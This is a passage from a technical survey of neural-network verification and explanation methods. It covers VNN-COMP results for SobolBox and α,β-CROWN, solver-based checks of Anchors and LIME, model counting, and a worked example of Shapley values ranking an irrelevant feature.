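In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues credited SobolBox with 1,122 statements that hold and α,β-CROWN with 1,493. SobolBox received 55 penalties when counterexamples had to violate the statement exactly on replay. With a tolerance of one in a million, its credited answers fell to 740 and its penalties rose to 437. α,β-CROWN had no penalties under either rule.

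The table shows the benchmarks on which SobolBox received credit for "holds" answers or received penalties. Where two numbers appear, the first is for exact replay and the second allows the tolerance.

| Benchmark | SobolBox: "holds" | SobolBox: penalties | α,β-CROWN: proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 795 / 413 | 21 / 403 | 433 |
| ACAS Xu | 118 | 1 | 139 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 107 | 0 | 194 |
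| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Engine-life predictors | 19 | 0 | 39 |
| Lattice networks | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Image generators | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3-SAT networks | 0 | 33 | 50 |

Answers are penalised for a false "holds" or for a missing or invalid counterexample. The tolerance moved 382 answers on the sentence classifiers from credited to penalised, so those penalties are for "holds" answers. The 33 penalties on the 3-SAT networks are probably for invalid counterexamples, since SobolBox got no credit for any of the 50 statements that hold there.

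The figure of 55 therefore understates the errors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 sentence problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647. At least 362 of SobolBox's 795 credited answers must conflict with one of those counterexamples, although the organisers credited both. With the tolerance, about half of SobolBox's "holds" answers on this benchmark count as wrong. Some of the conflicting counterexamples could be near-ties that violate the statement only because of the tolerance. Most probably aren't, because α,β-CROWN still found 662 counterexamples on a benchmark of the same size in 2026, when every counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region.

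On the other benchmarks, SobolBox received credit for 327 "holds" answers and at most one penalty for a false one. However, 166 of the 327 came from two benchmarks where all the statements, or all but one, were true, so a tool that always answered "holds" without making any queries would have done as well there. The counterexamples it found are better evidence for the search. SobolBox found 43 of the 47 for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, and all 17 for the lattice networks, which have two. It found only 215 of 647 for the sentence classifiers, which have 30.

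### Whether contest problems are typical

Competition problems can be harder than those an ordinary user would have. Designers adjusted the problems in a power-grid benchmark until a simple attack no longer easily found violations. The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out images that are easy to attack or verify.

This kind of selection doesn't explain the errors on the sentence classifiers, because the designers drew those problems at random from a larger set. About 60% of the statements were false, so a search that missed two thirds of the violations gave many false "holds" answers. A user whose statements are nearly all true would see far fewer errors from the same search.

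SobolBox made fewer errors the next year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 204 credited "holds" answers for it and two penalties, both on image generators. But SobolBox got no credit or penalties for "holds" answers on the sentence classifiers, so the improvement may come largely from answering fewer of the difficult problems.

Sampling wasn't always faster than proof. On the first 45 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, SobolBox took 64 to 70 seconds per problem, while α,β-CROWN typically proved the statement in about two seconds on a machine of equal cost. In 2025, SobolBox was faster on these problems, taking about 3 seconds compared with 8 for α,β-CROWN.

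### Checking Anchors rules with a solver

Researchers first made such comparisons of explanations on models simpler than neural networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested Anchors and LIME on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translated each path through a tree into a logical rule that adds a given number to the score if the input follows that path. A solver could then look for an input that satisfies an explanation but gets a different label.

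One example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The solver-based method returned a rule with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. No combination of the other features can change the label while these six stay fixed.

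Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if it has at least one such exception. Anchors' explanations were optimistic for more than 99% of inputs on two of their five datasets, and for more than 80% on two others. LIME's explanations were more often pessimistic, meaning they included features that the solver could drop.

Anchors aims for high precision, not perfection. A rule with 95% precision has exceptions by definition, so these numbers don't show that Anchors breaks its guarantee. The solver also considers every combination of feature values, including animals that don't exist. The toad is a more serious exception because it is in the dataset.

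*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) handles impossible inputs by extracting rules about how features go together, such as "animals that give milk have a backbone". The solver then ignores inputs that break these rules. The models were decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. With the extra rules, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. Most of the correct explanations still contained unnecessary features.

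*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the work on proving explanations with merged neurons, includes a more recent test on ordinary neural networks. It compared its verified method with Anchors and SIS, another sampling-based method for finding sufficient subsets. Both sampling methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. The same objection applies, since one exception, however rare, makes a subset count as a failure.

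### Counting the exceptions

To check a rule's claimed precision, an examiner has to know how many exceptions it has. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues encode the model and an Anchors explanation as one logical formula. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions, can then measure the explanation's quality. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a formal analysis that found Anchors' estimates of its own accuracy unrealistically high.

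Listing every solution would take too long, so counters often estimate the total. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes how ApproxMC, a leading counter, does this. ApproxMC adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. If n solutions are left after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2^m.

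Suppose a rule leaves 20 binary features free and so covers 1,048,576 inputs. If 9 exceptions remain after 12 constraints, the estimated total is 9 × 4,096 = 36,864, and the rule's precision is about 96.5%. The solver searches for exceptions directly, so this method can detect ones that are much too rare for random queries to find. The 2025 work extends it to binarized networks and produces certificates that a separate program can check.

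A count gives every combination of features equal weight, whereas Anchors samples from a distribution meant to resemble real data. The two can therefore give different precisions for the same rule even when both are correct. A bank would need the precision among real applicants, which an unweighted count doesn't provide.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

In formal methods, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued that Shapley values are misleading because they can rank features that are irrelevant by this definition above relevant ones.

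A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show this. It has two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1:

f = 7 − 6a − 8b + 8·ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Negative |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | Positive |

The input to explain is (1, 1). If a is fixed at 1, the label is always positive, and changing b doesn't affect the score. Fixing only b isn't sufficient, because changing a flips the label. The only minimal sufficient subset is therefore {a}, and b is irrelevant.

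The Shapley values reverse this ranking, giving 0 to the relevant feature, a, and −1 to the irrelevant one, b. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average score is 2. It is 1 when a is fixed, 0 when b is fixed and 1 when both are. Fixing a first lowers the average by 1, and fixing it after b raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is the mean of these changes, 0. Fixing b first lowers the average by 2, and fixing it after a changes nothing, so its value is −1, the whole difference between the average score and the score with both fixed.

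Part of the problem is the unusually high score of 7, which doesn't affect any label. If the method explains the label instead of the score, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0, the values are 0.375 for a and −0.125 for b. The ranking is now right, but b, the irrelevant feature, still doesn't get zero.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these values concern the average score, which b does lower, while relevance concerns what is enough to guarantee the label. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help an applicant who reads a zero as "this made no difference".

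One proposed correction keeps the Shapley formula but sets a subset's value to 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In this example, feature a gets 1 and feature b gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient subset sufficient. On the diamond at (0.5, 0.2), with a radius of 0.25, fixing either feature is sufficient, so each gets 0.5. The ordinary Shapley values there were 0 and 0.3.

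The corrected scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and they depend on the radius. On the diamond, both features get zero at any radius below 0.15 because the label cannot change. Computing the scores also requires a verifier call, instead of queries, for each of the 2^d subsets.

Constructed examples like this one don't show how often trained models have the problem. SHAP's good results in the 2022 comparison suggest that its highest scores often identify sufficient features, but that comparison didn't measure how often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

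### Attacks before proofs

Many verifiers combine the two approaches by searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof. If the search finds one, a single query to the network confirms it and no proof is needed. If the search fails, the statement could still be false, so the verifier goes on to compute bounds. NNV, for example, tries a fixed number of samples, then loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally an exact analysis where possible.

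The number of counterexamples found depends heavily on the search method. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most favours a violation and moves back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 known counterexamples, while SobolBox found 203. SuperSimple can use the gradient for all 30 features at once, but SobolBox has to find a direction from the outputs alone.

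Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It found none of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

### Statistical ranges

*NNV3* (2026) presents NNV's conformal mode as a complement to sound analysis for problems where guaranteed answers are intractable. This mode gives a range that probably contains the output. The simplest version draws 99 random inputs from a region and records the lowest score. For any network, another input drawn the same way has at least a 99% chance of scoring no lower, because each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the lowest score.

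This guarantee doesn't rule out counterexamples. In the larger square around (0.5, 0.2) on the diamond network, all 99 samples would probably be positive, so the method would report a positive lower limit even though one corner has the negative label.

A tool can't give such an answer in a competition that accepts only "holds", "violated" and "unknown". On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, NNV answered "holds" for 190 of 200 problems and earned the top score under exact replay, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 statements and found 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. Its developers didn't specify whether they used the conformal mode on this benchmark. In 2026, NNV claimed only 93 proofs there and received no penalties.

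### Giving the verifier less to do

Sampling can also reduce the number of verifier calls an explanation needs. Ignatiev and colleagues use a solver to check an explanation from Anchors or LIME, repair it if it is optimistic and shorten it if it is pessimistic. Suppose a sampling method proposes 100 pixels of a 784-pixel image as a sufficient subset. Checking the proposal takes one call and testing whether each pixel is necessary takes 100 more, whereas the deletion algorithm takes 784 calls when it starts from the full image. The reduction depends on the proposal being sufficient or nearly so. The results for Anchors on neural networks suggest that such proposals are uncommon.

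A counterexample search can also replace some of the verifier calls in the deletion algorithm, as in FaVeX. Neither shortcut weakens the final guarantee, because a verifier still proves that the remaining pixels are sufficient.

### The methods side by side

The last column gives the largest network mentioned here for each method, which may not be the largest the method can handle. For methods that only query the network, its size affects the time per query but not the kind of guarantee.

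| Method | Access needed | Unit of cost | Guarantee | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Labels | Query | A boundary crossing within a chosen tolerance | CIFAR-10 image classifiers |
| LIME and SHAP | Scores | Query | None about a region | ResNet50 |
| Anchors | Labels | Query | Precision above a target, with high confidence, on the sampled distribution | Two layers of 50 units |
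| Ecertify | Scores | Query | Estimated probability that fidelity holds in a box | ResNet50 |
| Randomized smoothing | Labels | Query | Constant label within a radius, with high confidence, for the smoothed classifier only | ImageNet classifiers |
| SobolBox | Scores | Query | Counterexamples can be confirmed; "holds" answers can be wrong | 67 million parameters, two inputs |
| Gradient attack | Gradients | Forward and backward pass | Counterexamples can be confirmed; a failed search proves nothing | 3.6 million parameters |
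| Conformal ranges | Scores | Query | Stated probability for a randomly drawn input | Size not reported |
| Model counting | Full weights | Solver call | Approximate share of inputs that are exceptions | Binarized networks |
| SplineCam | Full weights | Linear region | Exact boundary in a two-dimensional slice | VGG16 with one layer changed, 138 million parameters |
| α,β-CROWN | Full weights | Verifier call | Proof for every input in a region | VGG16, 138 million parameters |
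| FaVeX | Full weights | Verifier call, about one per feature | Proof that a subset is sufficient within a radius | 17 million parameters, with many features left unknown |
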